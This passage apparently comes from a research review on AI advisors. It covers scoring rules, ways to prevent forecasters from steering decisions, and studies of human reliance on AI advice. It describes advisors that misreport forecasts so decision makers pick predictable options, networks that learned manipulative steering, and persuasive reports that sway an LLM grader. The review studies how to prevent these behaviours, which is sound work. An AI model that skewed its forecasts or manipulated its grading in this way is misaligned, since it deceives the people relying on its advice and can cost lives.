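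No forecast of these patients' risk of death can be correct. If the forecast is above 70%, they get extra care and only 20% die. If it is 70% or lower, they don't get extra care and 90% die. The best score comes from forecasting 70%, which is as close to 90% as the forecast can get without triggering extra care. The expected Brier penalty is then 0.13, compared with at least 0.41 for any forecast that triggers the care. A predictor that maximised its score would therefore forecast 70%, and 90% of the patients would die instead of 20%.

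Asking for one forecast per option solves part of this problem. The correct answers are 90% without extra care and 20% with it, and they stay correct whatever the hospital decides. Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025) show in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* that this works if the forecast affects the outcome only through the decision and no hidden factor affects both the decision and the outcome. They also prove that without conditions like these, a causal diagram is not enough to guarantee that a correct forecast exists.

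The separation can fail in ordinary ways. If residents read the health office's forecast in the newspaper and stay at home, the forecast changes the number of infections whichever plan the office adopts. The separation can also fail when the options are vague. In an example from Hudson, a professor asks how much they would enjoy lunch at each of several restaurants without saying what they would order. A forecast that they won't enjoy the meal could lead them to order something cheap. Asking about each dish separately would prevent this.

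But separate forecasts bring back the incentive to steer the choice in Othman and Sandholm's example. If the advisor correctly reports that 90% would die without extra care and 20% with it, the hospital gives extra care and the advisor's expected penalty is 0.16. If it instead reports that more than 90% would die with extra care, the hospital withholds it and the expected penalty falls to 0.09. Boeken and colleagues prove that ordinary proper scoring rules generally fail to produce correct forecasts, even where correct forecasts exist.

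### Choosing at random

The advisor in these examples can lie safely because nobody will try the option it lies about. Chen, Kash and colleagues (2014), in *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making*, remove that safety by giving every option some chance of selection. They also divide the advisor's score by the chosen option's probability of selection. A score that accounts for how the decision maker chose is called a decision scoring rule.

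Let Rₐ be the probability that the office picks option a, and Sₐ the score the advisor would expect for its forecast if the office picked that option. The advisor's overall expected score is

Σ Rₐ × (Sₐ / Rₐ) = Σ Sₐ

The probabilities cancel, so the advisor expects the same total score as if the office tried every option, and it can't change that total by influencing the choice. Suppose the office picks the option with the better forecast 90% of the time and the other option 10%. An honest advisor expects −0.693 − 0.562 = −1.255. If it instead states 20% for option 1, it expects −0.916 − 0.562 = −1.479, so the lie now lowers its expected score.

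Chen and colleagues compare the office to a teaching assistant who has time to mark only one question in each exam. If the assistant might mark any question, and gives more weight to those they are less likely to mark, students have reason to prepare for all of them.

Choosing at random can make the problem worse if the scores are not weighted correctly. *Information Elicitation for Decision Making* (Chen and Kash, 2011) describes a market in which forecasters take turns revising the stated chances of success for two options, and the decision maker picks each option with a probability proportional to its stated chance. The scoring rule works for a single forecaster. But in the market, if the stated chances are correct at 80% and 70%, the next forecaster gains by changing both to 75%, and the decision maker can no longer tell which option is better.

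If the choice is random, the office must sometimes adopt the worse plan. It can make this rare, but if an option has a 1% chance of selection, its score must be multiplied by 100 when it is chosen. *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (2023) points out that rewards then vary enormously and the decision maker risks large losses. Hudson adds that people often can't commit to a sufficiently bad option. A hospital, for example, could hardly withhold extra care from one patient in a hundred to keep its advisor honest. Hudson also notes that training a model with tiny probabilities takes enormous amounts of data.

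*Proxy Forecasting* suggests asking about something the decision maker will observe whatever it decides. For example, the health office could ask the advisor to forecast what share of residents will say in a survey that they would talk to a contact tracer, and run the survey whichever plan it adopts. The office could then always pick the plan that looks best. But residents who say they would talk to a tracer may not do so when one visits.

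Training in a simulator is another way to avoid the risk of choosing a plan at random, because a developer can score the forecasts for every option and add up the scores. This gives the same total as random choice without anyone having to carry out the worse plan.

### Offsetting the advisor's own stake

An advisor may also gain from the decision itself. In *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts*, Boutilier (2011) imagines a mayor who will hold a ceremony in the park unless rain is too likely, in which case the town will rent a banquet hall. The weather forecaster is related to the hall's owner and might get a small kickback.

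Suppose the mayor rents the hall if the stated chance of rain is above 40%, and the forecaster believes it is 35%. Saying 41% raises the expected Brier penalty by 0.06² = 0.0036, so any kickback worth more than that makes the lie worthwhile. Boutilier proposes adjusting the forecaster's reward to offset their stake in the decision. If the kickback is worth 0.1 points, the mayor deducts 0.1 points from the forecaster's reward whenever the town rents the hall. The forecaster's total reward then depends only on accuracy.

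This requires the mayor to know what the kickback is worth. Boutilier also derives limits on how far the forecaster will misreport, and how much the mayor can lose, when the mayor knows that value only roughly. The method doesn't help with Othman and Sandholm's problem, because it assumes that the decision doesn't affect the forecast event, just as the mayor's choice of where to hold the ceremony doesn't affect whether it rains.

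An AI advisor could have a similar stake if its developer earned a commission on taxi rides and rewarded the advisor for bookings. The developer could subtract that reward because its size is known. Whatever tendencies a model picked up from training on users' approval would be much harder to subtract. According to *The Endogeneity of Miscalibration* (2026), when an advisor benefits from approval, a decision maker who designs the approval rule does best with one under which an honest report no longer earns the advisor the most.

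### Paying for good results

Othman and Sandholm found a scoring rule for success or failure that works by treating the two differently, and Chen and Kash give its formula. If p is the stated chance of success for the option the office picks, the advisor gets 2p − p² points for a success and −p² for a failure. This subtracts the usual Brier penalty and adds one point for success.

An advisor that believes an option's chance of success is q gets its highest expected score by stating q, and that score is q². In the outbreak example, this is 0.25 for option 1 and 0.0625 for option 2, so the advisor now benefits if the office picks the better option. A smaller bonus might not be enough. With half a point for success, an honest advisor would expect −0.06 points from an option with a 20% chance of success and −0.02 from one with a 5% chance, so it would again gain by steering the office towards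 the worse one.

The health office cares about more than success or failure, since 50 infections are better than 250. In *Decision Scoring Rules*, Oesterheld and Conitzer study how to pay an advisor when the decision maker can give every result a utility. They show that the payments that encourage honest forecasts and the best recommendation amount to giving or selling the advisor shares in the project, with each share paying, for example, one dollar per unit of utility. If the price rises with every share sold, an advisor that expects each share to pay 60 dollars will buy until the price reaches 60 dollars. Its purchases reveal the expected utility of its recommended plan, and owning shares gives it a reason to recommend the best plan.

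These payments cannot strictly reward honesty about anything else in the outcome distribution, such as the chance of more than 700 infections. Any extra reward for getting the distribution right gives the advisor a reason to favor predictable options again. In one of Oesterheld and Conitzer's examples, the best action has m equally likely results, and a bad action always has the same bad result. A version of the Brier score in which higher is better gives an honest advisor 1 for the bad action and 1/m for the best one, or 0.1 if there are ten possible results.

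Boeken and colleagues show that adding a suitably scaled accuracy score to a utility payment can make correct forecasts the best policy. But Oesterheld and Conitzer's theorem covers every belief the advisor might hold, so any fixed reward for accuracy across many outcomes must still lead to the worse option in some close choices. If the reward is small, the advisor will steer only between options of nearly equal value, and the office loses little.

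Rewarding by utility has a larger drawback for an outcome advisor, because someone has to write down the utility function that the advisor was supposed to make unnecessary. The reward also gives the advisor a goal in the world, which its designers were trying to avoid. Hudson points out that the method can fail if the results change what the decision maker wants or how honestly they can report it.

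### Scoring forecasts that nobody reads

In 2017, Armstrong and Xavier O'Rorke proposed the counterfactual oracle. (An "oracle" is an AI that only answers questions.) Before anyone reads a forecast, a random draw determines whether to hide it. In perhaps 1% of cases, nobody sees the forecast until the event is over, and only those cases count towards the score. A forecast that nobody has read can't influence events, so the AI scores best by predicting what would happen if nobody read it.

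In the intensive care example, that forecast is a 90% death rate, assuming that doctors give no extra care without a warning. When the hospital does see the forecast, it gives extra care and 20% of the patients die. The forecast looks badly wrong afterwards, but it led to the right treatment.

The hidden cases are a serious drawback here because those patients miss the extra care they need. Training also gets feedback from only one case in a hundred. The hidden cases only show what doctors do without advice, so if doctors never give extra care unprompted, nobody can score a forecast about it. The AI would then have no reason either to misreport that forecast or to get it right.

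### Cancelling the advantage of predictable options

The steering incentive under the Brier score comes from the term q(1 − q), the penalty that even an honest forecaster expects. Boeken and colleagues propose scoring the advisor on an estimate of the distance between its forecast and the true distribution, which leaves this term out. For a yes/no event with forecast p and true probability q, two independent results under the same option are enough to make this estimate. If y₁ and y₂ are 1 for success and 0 for failure, the average of (y₁ − p)(y₂ − p) is (q − p)². An honest advisor then expects a penalty of zero whichever option the decision maker picks. A hospital with many similar patients could use this method, but a city facing a single outbreak could not, because it would see only one result.

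Hudson removes the same advantage with a second forecaster. Each forecaster receives its own score for the option the office picks, minus the other's:

score of forecaster 1 = s(p₁, y) − s(p₂, y)

Here s is a symmetric, strictly proper scoring rule such as the log score. The two results always add up to zero, so Hudson calls the competition zero-sum. If both forecasters are honest, each gets zero whichever option the office picks, so neither gains from influencing the choice.

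The proof has to rule out lies that both forecasters tell. Suppose both give option 1 a 20% chance, so the office picks option 2. Hudson's decision rule uses the more favourable of the two forecasts for each option, so either forecaster could switch to the honest 50%, get option 1 picked, and expect to beat the other by −0.693 − (−0.916) = 0.223. Exaggeration fails for a similar reason. If one forecaster's exaggerated forecast leads the office to a poor option, the other can forecast that option honestly and win. Both forecasters expect exactly zero in any equilibrium, so a pair of forecasts can't be an equilibrium if either forecaster could expect more than zero by changing theirs.

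Hudson also proves that no other kind of symmetric score achieves this, so a developer is unlikely to arrive at one that works by accident. The guarantee is weaker for the options that the office rejects, because the forecasters gain nothing by being honest about them. The office can strengthen it by sometimes choosing at random. Under certain conditions, the random choice needs to include only options that the office would be willing to adopt, so it doesn't have to risk a catastrophic plan.

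The proof's main weakness is that it assumes both forecasters know the true probabilities. An example from Chen and colleagues suggests what can go wrong when they don't. A company will invest in solar or wind energy, and an expert believes solar has a 1/3 chance of making a profit and wind a 2/5 chance. The expert is scored on improving the previous forecast, which is right about wind but gives solar a 2/3 chance. If the expert is honest, the company picks wind and the expert earns nothing, because the previous forecast for wind needed no correction. If the expert says wind has no chance, the company picks solar, and the expert expects to earn 2/9 of a point for correcting the solar forecast.

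Hudson's score contains a similar subtraction. Suppose the second forecaster wrongly gives option 2 in the outbreak example a 45% chance, and the office averages the two forecasts, which Hudson's theory also allows. If the first forecaster reports honestly, the averages are 50% for option 1 and 35% for option 2. If it lowers its figure for option 1 to 10%, that average falls to 30%. The office then picks option 2, and the first forecaster beats its rival by 0.2² = 0.04 on the Brier score. Using the more favourable forecast for each option would defeat this lie, but it would also let the most overoptimistic forecaster decide.

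Hudson tested the idea on small neural networks in an artificial world with eight options and eight possible outcomes. Hudson designed the training so that a network could improve its score by changing the decision maker's choice. Networks without a competitor became the most accurate about whichever option the decision maker picked. But after an early improvement, their accuracy across all options fell sharply, and the decision maker's results stopped improving. The decline reinforced itself, because the worse the forecast for an option was, the more the training favoured keeping that option from being picked. With zero-sum scores, both accuracy and the decision maker's results continued to improve.

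In a second experiment, Hudson tried to train steering out of networks that had already learned it. Cutting the link between forecasts and choices reduced the steering. Zero-sum competition between two differing forecasts from the same network reduced it faster and further, perhaps because the decision maker tried a wider range of options during training. The differing forecasts did not lead to dishonesty, which is somewhat reassuring about the assumption of equal knowledge, although the experiment was limited to a toy world.

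### Whether training on past events avoids the problem

Training an advisor only on past events doesn't directly reward steering, so it can satisfy LawZero's condition of consequence invariance. But this holds only if nobody has acted on the advisor's own forecasts, which is no longer true once a developer retrains it on events from after its release.

In the intensive care unit, this can go wrong without any manipulation. A predictor trained on patients who got no extra care forecasts a 90% risk of death. That is above the 70% threshold, so the hospital starts giving extra care, and only 20% of the next group die. Retrained on that group, the predictor forecasts 20%, the hospital stops the extra care, and deaths go back up to 90%. The cycle then repeats with further retraining. Boeken and colleagues prove that correct forecasts can stay the same from one retraining to the next if the predictor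 gives a forecast for each option and is scored suitably.

Hudson lists four routes by which a predictor might come to steer even if nobody trained it to:

- The model may search through possible forecasts for the one with the highest expected score, either because its developers built it that way or because it learned to.
- Selection may do what training didn't, for example if customers keep the advisor with the best record and drop its competitors.
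- A model that learned to score well on past events may continue to pursue high scores after release, when it knows that it can influence the results.
- Developers may one day build powerful models by methods other than the gradual adjustment of weights, and the usual argument about what training rewards would not apply to them.

The second route seems the most likely in the near term, because it requires nothing unusual inside the model. A company that compares advisors by how well calibrated their forecasts are for the plans that clients adopt would favour an advisor that steers clients towards predictable plans, and might never notice the steering.

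An advisor can also influence its score through the grading. If a language model reads the advisor's report before judging whether the plan succeeded, a persuasive report might earn a better grade for the same result. Della Penna (2026), in *Beyond Self-Resolution*, proves that honest advice remains the best policy if

γ > D + 2Lε

Here γ is what the advisor gains from honesty when the grading is independent, and D is the most it can gain from the decision. L measures how strongly its reward depends on the grade, and ε is how far its report can shift the probabilities of the possible grades. If the advisor gains 0.05 points from honesty, L is 1 and it has no stake in the decision, its report must shift those probabilities by less than 2.5 percentage points. Turtel and colleagues' training setup avoids the problem because the system that recorded the outcomes did not receive the forecasts.

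### Evidence from systems that learn

Wang and Pfeiffer (2022), in *Decision Market Based Learning For Multi-agent Contextual Bandit Problems*, tested whether simple learning programs would learn to steer a decision maker's choice. The decision maker had to pick one of two urns and wanted the type with mostly red balls. Several programs each received private clues about the urns, revised one another's forecasts in turn, and learned from their scores. When the decision maker chose at random and divided each score by the probability of picking that urn, the programs quickly learned to report accurately. When it always picked the urn with the better forecast, they developed manipulative behaviour, although the decisions were often surprisingly good.

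These programs and Hudson's networks are much simpler than language models, and both learned from scores that their forecasts could influence. They show that this kind of training can produce steering, but not that a language model trained on old news would steer.

Yamin and colleagues' experiments come closer to a real advisor. The small language models they tested changed their probabilities after learning how bad each mistake would be, so their forecasts depended on the decision ahead. But the models weren't competing for an accuracy score, and they may have shifted their probabilities only because they confused how likely an event was with how much it mattered.

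Researchers could test for steering more directly with pairs of questions. Both questions would contain the same evidence about two plans, but only one would say that the office will adopt the plan with the better forecast and score the advisor on the result. If a model understated the less predictable plan's chance of success only in that question, it would be steering the choice in the way Othman and Sandholm described. The researchers would need the true probabilities for both plans, which they could get from a simulator.

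## Advice with and without a recommendation

People can misuse advice even if the advisor never tries to steer them. They may follow it when it is wrong (over-reliance) or reject it when it is right (under-reliance). An advisor that forecasts outcomes without recommending an option gives people less to follow blindly, but may also make good advice easier to ignore.

### How researchers measure reliance

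Over-reliance is a behavior, so it differs from trust. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) point out in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* that people also rely on a system for reasons other than trust, such as saving time. Their examples of over-reliance include lawyers who submitted a court brief citing six cases that a language model had made up.

The usual measures are two fractions:

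over-reliance = wrong suggestions followed / all wrong suggestions

under-reliance = right suggestions rejected / all right suggestions

Suppose an advisor recommends the better route to the airport on 15 mornings and the worse route on 5. A traveller who follows 12 of the good recommendations and 4 of the bad ones has an under-reliance of 20% and an over-reliance of 80%.

The 80% may overstate the advisor's influence, because the traveller might have made some of those mistakes alone. *AI Knows Best?* (2025), a study of decisions about tutoring, also applied its measure of over-reliance to a group that saw no AI suggestions. That group scored significantly lower than the groups that saw suggestions, and the difference estimates the harm from bad advice better than the raw percentage does.

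Another solution is to ask people for a decision before showing them the advice. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments, 20 of which worked this way. Researchers can then count how often people who were initially wrong switched to right advice, and how often people who were initially right resisted wrong advice. But asking first may change how people behave. Le, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the New XAI*, cite studies in which radiologists who judged an X-ray before seeing the AI's answer used it less, even though the AI was more accurate.

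Neither fraction fits an outcome advisor directly, because a forecast doesn't name an option to follow. Researchers would have to tell people the cost of each result and check whether they chose the option with the lowest true expected cost. Suppose a traveller would lose 150 euros by being late, and the advisor gives the 12-euro train an 85% chance of arriving in time when the true chance is 60%. According to the forecasts, the train costs 34.50 euros on average and the taxi 38.50. The train's true expected cost is 72 euros, so a traveller who takes it because of the forecast is over-relying on the advisor, even if the train arrives in time.

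### The same warning as an instruction and as a flag

Prescriptive advice recommends an action, while descriptive advice gives information about the situation. *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making* (Adam, Balagopalan and colleagues, 2022) compared the two in an experiment with 438 clinicians and 516 non-experts. Each participant read eight summaries of calls to a fictitious crisis hotline, each about a man in a mental health emergency, and decided whether to send medical help or call the police. The researchers randomly varied whether a summary described the man as white or African-American and whether it mentioned that he was Muslim.

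Some participants worked alone, and others got advice from one of two versions of GPT-2, an early language model. One version was much more likely to suggest calling the police if the man was African-American or Muslim, and the other treated the groups alike. The advice was either an instruction ("our model thinks you should call for police help") or a flag ("our model has flagged this call for risk of violence").

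The table shows how much the advice multiplied the odds that a participant would call the police. If a participant would otherwise have a 30% chance of calling, an odds ratio of 2.82 raises that chance to about 55%, and a ratio of 0.87 lowers it to 27%.

| | Instruction | Flag |
|---|---|---|
| Clinicians, biased model | 2.82 | 0.87 |
| Clinicians, unbiased model | 2.74 | 1.57 |
| Non-experts, biased model | 3.82 | 0.99 |
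| Non-experts, unbiased model | 2.87 | 1.18 |

Among participants who received the biased model's instructions, clinicians had 1.54 times higher odds of calling the police on African-American men than on white men, and non-experts had 1.55 times higher odds. Participants who received no advice, or only the model's flags, showed no such difference.

Flags also weakened the influence of the unbiased model's advice, from 2.74 to 1.57 among clinicians and from 2.87 to 1.18 among non-experts. The drop among clinicians is less certain because the confidence intervals overlap. Adam and colleagues measured unequal treatment and did not grade each decision as right or wrong, so their results can't show how many good decisions the weaker influence might have prevented.

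The flags carried the same information as the instructions. A flag appeared exactly when the other format would have recommended calling the police, and the researchers had told everyone to call the police only if they thought the man might turn violent. Someone who thought this through would have responded to both formats the same way. So the flags had a weaker effect because of their wording, and this doesn't show that people understood the situation any better.

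One sign that clinicians used the flags with some judgement is that they responded only to the unbiased model's flags, although they followed both models' instructions about equally. Adam and colleagues suggest that the biased model recommended calling the police so often that clinicians found its flags unreasonable.

### How much evidence people demand

A recommendation can also change which mistakes people make without changing how many. Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, tested this with 290 people in the United Kingdom, who judged whether a theme was present in sets of 16 words. Some worked alone, while others had help from an AI that was right 70% of the time. The AI gave either a recommendation, a recommendation with further information, or only tools for exploring the evidence.

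The analysis uses two quantities from signal detection theory. Sensitivity measures how well a person tells puzzles with the theme from puzzles without it. The criterion measures how much evidence the person demands before answering "yes". If H is the share of "yes" answers when the theme is present, and F is the share when it is absent, then

sensitivity = Z(H) − Z(F)

criterion = −0.5 × [Z(H) + Z(F)]

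Z converts a share into a position on the normal curve, so 50% becomes 0, 69% becomes 0.5 and 84% becomes 1. The two participants below are invented, and the theme is present in half of the puzzles.

| | "Yes" when present | "Yes" when absent | Sensitivity | Criterion | Right answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First participant | 69% | 31% | 1 | 0 | 69% |
| Second participant | 84% | 50% | 1 | −0.5 | 67% |

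The two participants are almost equally accurate, but the second demands less evidence and makes many more false alarms. If the task were to match suspects to evidence, the second participant would accuse far more innocent people.

Benk and Miller found no significant difference in accuracy or overall sensitivity between the groups. But compared with working without AI, a recommendation alone lowered the criterion by 0.19, and a recommendation with an explanation lowered it by 0.34. Knowing more about such puzzles improved people's sensitivity but did not prevent this shift. People who could explore the evidence without a recommendation had a criterion 0.09 lower than people without AI, which was not a significant difference. They took 48.5 seconds per puzzle on average, compared with 28.9 for people who saw only a recommendation.

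The case against recommendations is weaker than this contrast makes it seem. The gap between −0.09 and −0.19 is small when each estimate has a standard error of 0.06, so the experiment supports the claim that recommendations shift the criterion more strongly than the claim that omitting them prevents the shift. People without AI were also very strict, with a criterion of about 1.16, and missed many themes that were there. Demanding less evidence brought people closer to neutral, and whether that is harmful depends on how bad a false alarm is compared with a miss.

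### Evidence for every option

Tim Miller, who co-wrote that study, had earlier proposed an alternative called evaluative AI, which presents evidence for and against several options and leaves the choice to the user. *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (2025) contrasts it with systems that "recommend and defend", which give an answer and then explain why it is correct.

Le and colleagues tested a version of this with 302 people, who judged whether houses had sold for a low, medium or high price. The researchers defined a feature's weight as evidence as the logarithm of how many times more common it is among houses in one price range than among the rest. For example, if 60% of expensive houses are well built and 20% of other houses are, good construction has a weight of log 3, or about 1.1, in favour of a high price.

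One group saw the AI's prediction and the evidence behind it. A second saw that evidence but not the prediction, and a third saw the evidence for all three price ranges. The AI was wrong on 6 of the 12 houses.

| | Prediction and its evidence | Evidence for the hidden prediction | Evidence for every price range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over-reliance | 73.9% | 54.2% | 53.3% |
| Under-reliance | 17.8% | 41.3% | 24.4% |
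| Brier score | 0.290 | 0.295 | 0.267 |

Evidence for every price range gave the best Brier score and took no longer than the other formats. It reduced over-reliance by about 21 percentage points but increased under-reliance by about 7. However, no group worked without AI, so some of the 53.3% may be mistakes people would have made anyway.

The advantage of hiding the prediction also depends on how often the AI is wrong. Suppose people relied on a better AI at the same rates, and everyone who avoided a wrong prediction found the right answer. Hiding the prediction would then gain about 10 right answers per 100 houses and lose about 3 if the AI is right half the time, but gain 2 and lose 6 if it is right 90% of the time. The gains and losses balance at an accuracy of about 76%. This is only a rough guide, because people would probably rely more on an AI they knew to be accurate. Still, a test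 in which the AI is wrong half the time clearly favours hiding the prediction.

*An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework* (Kornowicz, 2024) added the missing group without AI. Its 375 participants in Germany estimated the probability that each of four strangers earned more than the median income. They knew 20 facts about each stranger, such as age and education, and were paid more for better estimates. The AI was right about 15 of the 20 people in the sample.

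| | Brier score | Seconds per estimate |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 0.200 | 41 |
| AI's probability | 0.173 | 41 |
| Evidence for and against | 0.185 | 56 |
| Probability and evidence | 0.201 | 57 |
| Evidence on request (evaluative AI) | 0.230 | 52 |

The differences in Brier score were not statistically significant, which is unsurprising with only four estimates per person. Evaluative AI had the worst average, so the results don't support it. Only 63% of its users opened the evidence in every round. When explaining their estimates, people in all the AI groups also mentioned fewer of the strangers' characteristics than people working alone did, so leaving out the AI's answer did not make people reason as they would without AI.

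The AI's probability, which Kornowicz calls a recommendation, was a forecast of the fact in question, much like an outcome advisor's 85% for the train. The group that saw only this number did best on average and was as fast as the group without AI. An advisor can therefore leave out the recommendation without overloading the reader with arguments for and against each option. But these participants only had to state a probability, whereas a traveller also has to weigh it against the price of a taxi.

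### People and AI together

When a person makes the final choice, the hope is that the person and the AI together will do better than either alone. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. On average, people with AI did better than people alone (Hedges' g = 0.64), but worse than whichever was better alone, the person or the AI (g = −0.23). Hedges' g is roughly the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation.

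The result depended on whether people or the AI did better alone. When people did better, people and the AI together outperformed either alone (0.46). When the AI did better, adding a person made its results worse (−0.54). For example, in spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI alone was right 73% of the time, people alone 55%, and people with the AI 69%. In identifying birds, where the AI was also right 73% of the time, people alone were right 81% of the time and people with the AI 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI.

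Most of those experiments used older kinds of AI. An update by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, covers 420 papers on generative AI, which includes chatbots. People with AI again did better than people alone (0.53) but worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI (−0.35). The second figure comes from only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons, because few experiments tested the AI alone. AI agents found the papers and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked only small samples of the agents' work.

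This pattern has exceptions. In *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (2026), GPT-4o answered 71% of questions correctly, better than the average person, but people working with it did better than either. They also improved on questions that the AI could not solve alone. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026), people solved logic problems with an AI that was right 60% of the time. Those who saw only its answer got 48.5% right, and those who also saw an explanation written by a language model got 72.5%. Such explanations did not help significantly on visual puzzles.

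Explanations can also make a wrong recommendation more convincing. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), explanations made people rely on the AI more, and much of that increase came in cases where the AI was wrong. People may need to learn from experience which explanations to believe. In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025) re-examined the studies from the 2024 meta-analysis and found that only 10 of 74 told participants the right answer after each case. When participants got explanations without this feedback, the person and the AI together did worse than the better of the two alone (−0.31). When they got both, the estimate was positive (0.30), but its interval included zero. None of the studies randomly varied feedback, so other differences between them could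 explain the gap.

The meta-analyses compare people with and without AI, not advice with and without a recommendation, so they don't settle whether an advisor should name a choice. They also rely on tasks that somebody can score, such as telling fake reviews from real ones, but whether 30 fewer infections justify spending another 100,000 dollars depends on what the city values.

### When a forecast amounts to a recommendation

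An advisor can favour one option without writing "choose this". One test of neutrality is whether two people with different priorities could read the same answer and sensibly choose differently. The forecasts for the train and the taxi pass this test because the better choice depends on how much the traveller would lose by being late.

The order of the options matters more as the list gets longer. Sorting by price puts the train first, and sorting by the chance of arriving in time puts the taxi first. With two options, the traveller will probably read both. But Zeiser (2024), in *Owning Decisions*, describes a recruiter, Susan, who uses an AI to rank many job applications. If she reads only the first ten, the ranking has in effect rejected everyone else. An outcome advisor could let the reader choose what to sort by, or shuffle the options, although shuffling would make a list of 200 much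 harder to use.

Leaving an option out has a stronger effect than moving it down the list. In the outbreak example, only the telephone line meets the 5% rule for overspending, so an advisor that listed nothing else would in effect be recommending it. The office is partly responsible for this result because it set the rule, but it can reconsider the rule only if the advisor also mentions contact tracing and its 7% risk of overspending.

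A forecast can also be so lopsided that only one choice makes sense. Suppose it snows, the taxi costs no more than the train, and the taxi has a 93% chance of arriving by nine while the train has a 35% chance. Nearly every traveller should take the taxi, and leaving out the recommendation doesn't preserve any real choice.

But a wrong forecast of this kind can mislead people as badly as a wrong recommendation. For one house in Le and colleagues' experiment, the evidence all pointed to a medium price and strongly against a high one. Every participant chose medium, but the right answer was high.

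Forecasts can also be lopsided because the table leaves out an outcome. Sealing off the district could beat every other plan on both cost and infections, but it would look much worse if the table also showed how many people would have to stay at home for three months.

### Whose decision it is

Zeiser's main objection to recommendations would apply even if they were always accurate. He distinguishes three kinds of responsibility. Accountability concerns who deserves blame or praise for a decision, answerability concerns who can explain and justify it, and attributability concerns whose values it expresses. A person can have one kind without having all three, as when a manager takes the blame for an employee's decision.

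Suppose an advisor tells the health office to adopt contact tracing, and the director signs the order. The director is still accountable if the money runs out. But the recommendation is based on the judgment that fewer infections are worth a 7% risk of overspending. If the director never considered that trade-off, the decision reflects the values of the advisor or whoever trained it, and the director may struggle to defend it to the city council.

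Zeiser suggests three remedies. Users could learn which values a system relies on and endorse them, they could adjust the system to their own values, or the system could provide only information. The second remedy can preserve much of the convenience of a recommendation. For example, an advisor could say, "Take the train if being late would cost you less than 200 euros, and the taxi if it would cost more." Every traveller gets a recommendation but still judges the cost of being late.

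Providing only information does not completely remove the problem, because someone still has to decide what to measure, which data to collect and which errors matter most. Zeiser cites commercial systems for classifying faces by gender, which made the most mistakes on women with darker skin, largely because their training data was unrepresentative. An advisor that forecasts recorded infections instead of actual ones makes plans that reduce testing look better, even if it recommends nothing. Zeiser therefore treats ownership as a matter of degree. A director who reads forecasts still relies on other people's judgements, but makes more of the important ones personally.

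The main reply is that owning a decision may not justify worse results. If a hospital's system reliably picks the better treatment and doctors with only its forecasts do so less often, withholding its recommendation harms patients so that doctors can feel the choice was theirs. With the fake hotel reviews, for example, letting people overrule the AI reduced correct answers from 73 to 69 per 100. In an emergency, another 20 seconds of thought can also cause harm.

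In medicine, *Evaluating the impact of prediction models* calls a bare probability "assistive" and a probability turned into a recommendation "directive". It reports a common view that directive advice has a greater effect on decisions, and therefore on patients' health, but adds that hardly any studies had compared the two directly. According to *Clinician perspectives and recommendations regarding design of clinical prediction models*, Kappen and colleagues favoured the directive approach after studying a model that predicts nausea after surgery. Directive advice suits this case well because almost every patient wants to avoid nausea and the treatment has to come in time.

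This reply is strongest where people agree on the goal and someone has checked the advice against many results. It is much weaker for treatment near the end of life, where patients may disagree about whether to aim for more time or more comfort, and for a city weighing infections, money and freedom of movement. Even in medicine, there is little evidence that people working with AI save lives. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review of 140 studies, found that most measured short-term performance on a task rather than patient outcomes.

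An advisor could also give its forecasts first and add a recommendation only if the user asks for one or has already made a provisional choice. Le and colleagues describe earlier experiments in which such delays reduced over-reliance, but also made decisions take longer and lowered people's trust in the AI. People who choose first may also stick with their own answer when the AI has a better one, as in the case of the radiologists who judged first.

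## Whether people decide better when shown a distribution

An advisor that leaves the choice to its reader is useful only if the reader can use its probabilities to decide. Researchers have tested this most thoroughly on a smaller version of the airport problem, deciding when to leave for the bus.

### Catching a bus

In *Uncertainty Displays Using Quantile Dotplots or CDFs Improve Transit Decision-Making*, Fernandes, Walls and colleagues (2018) had 408 people decide online when to walk to a bus stop. In one of three scenarios, the participant was watching television before meeting friends for brunch. Each minute at home earned 8 coins, each minute at brunch earned 14, and each minute at the stop cost 14. Anyone who missed the bus had to take a later one. After each decision, the computer drew an arrival time at random from the forecast distribution and showed the participant the result.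 Participants made up to 40 decisions each, and their coins counted towards a bonus of about one to two dollars.

Each participant saw one of ten displays in a mock-up of a phone app. One gave a single predicted time, as most such apps do. Three added a probability in words, and six showed the distribution as a graph. The researchers graded each decision by its expected payoff over all possible arrivals, so that luck didn't affect the grade.

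The best display was a quantile dotplot with 50 dots. People who used it earned 97% of the best possible expected payoff (95% interval: 95% to 98%), 5 percentage points more than people who saw a single time (2 to 8 points). Their results also varied less, with a standard deviation of 3 percentage points, 4 less than with the single time. A curve showing the chance of still catching the bus at each moment did nearly as well.

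A quantile dotplot cuts a distribution into equally likely slices and draws one dot for each. With 20 dots, each dot stands for a 5% chance. The train to the airport would get 12 dots at 8:40, 5 at 8:56, 2 at 9:20 and 1 at 10:00. A traveller can count the three dots after nine o'clock and see that the chance of being late is 15%.

The drawback is that a plot with few dots rounds the probabilities. With 20 dots, the taxi's 7% chance of being late becomes a single dot, or 5%, and a disaster with a 0.5% chance would probably get no dot even in a plot of 50. Adding many more dots doesn't solve this on a phone, because earlier work found that people then read the plot no better than an ordinary curve. An advisor would have to mention rare disasters separately.

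### Why a sentence did worse

Each of the three text displays gave the bus's predicted arrival time and a second time, with a 60%, 85% or 99% chance that the bus would arrive then or later. People using the 60% and 99% versions did nearly as well as those using the 20-dot plot. Those using the 85% version did little better than people shown only the predicted time, and they hardly improved with practice.

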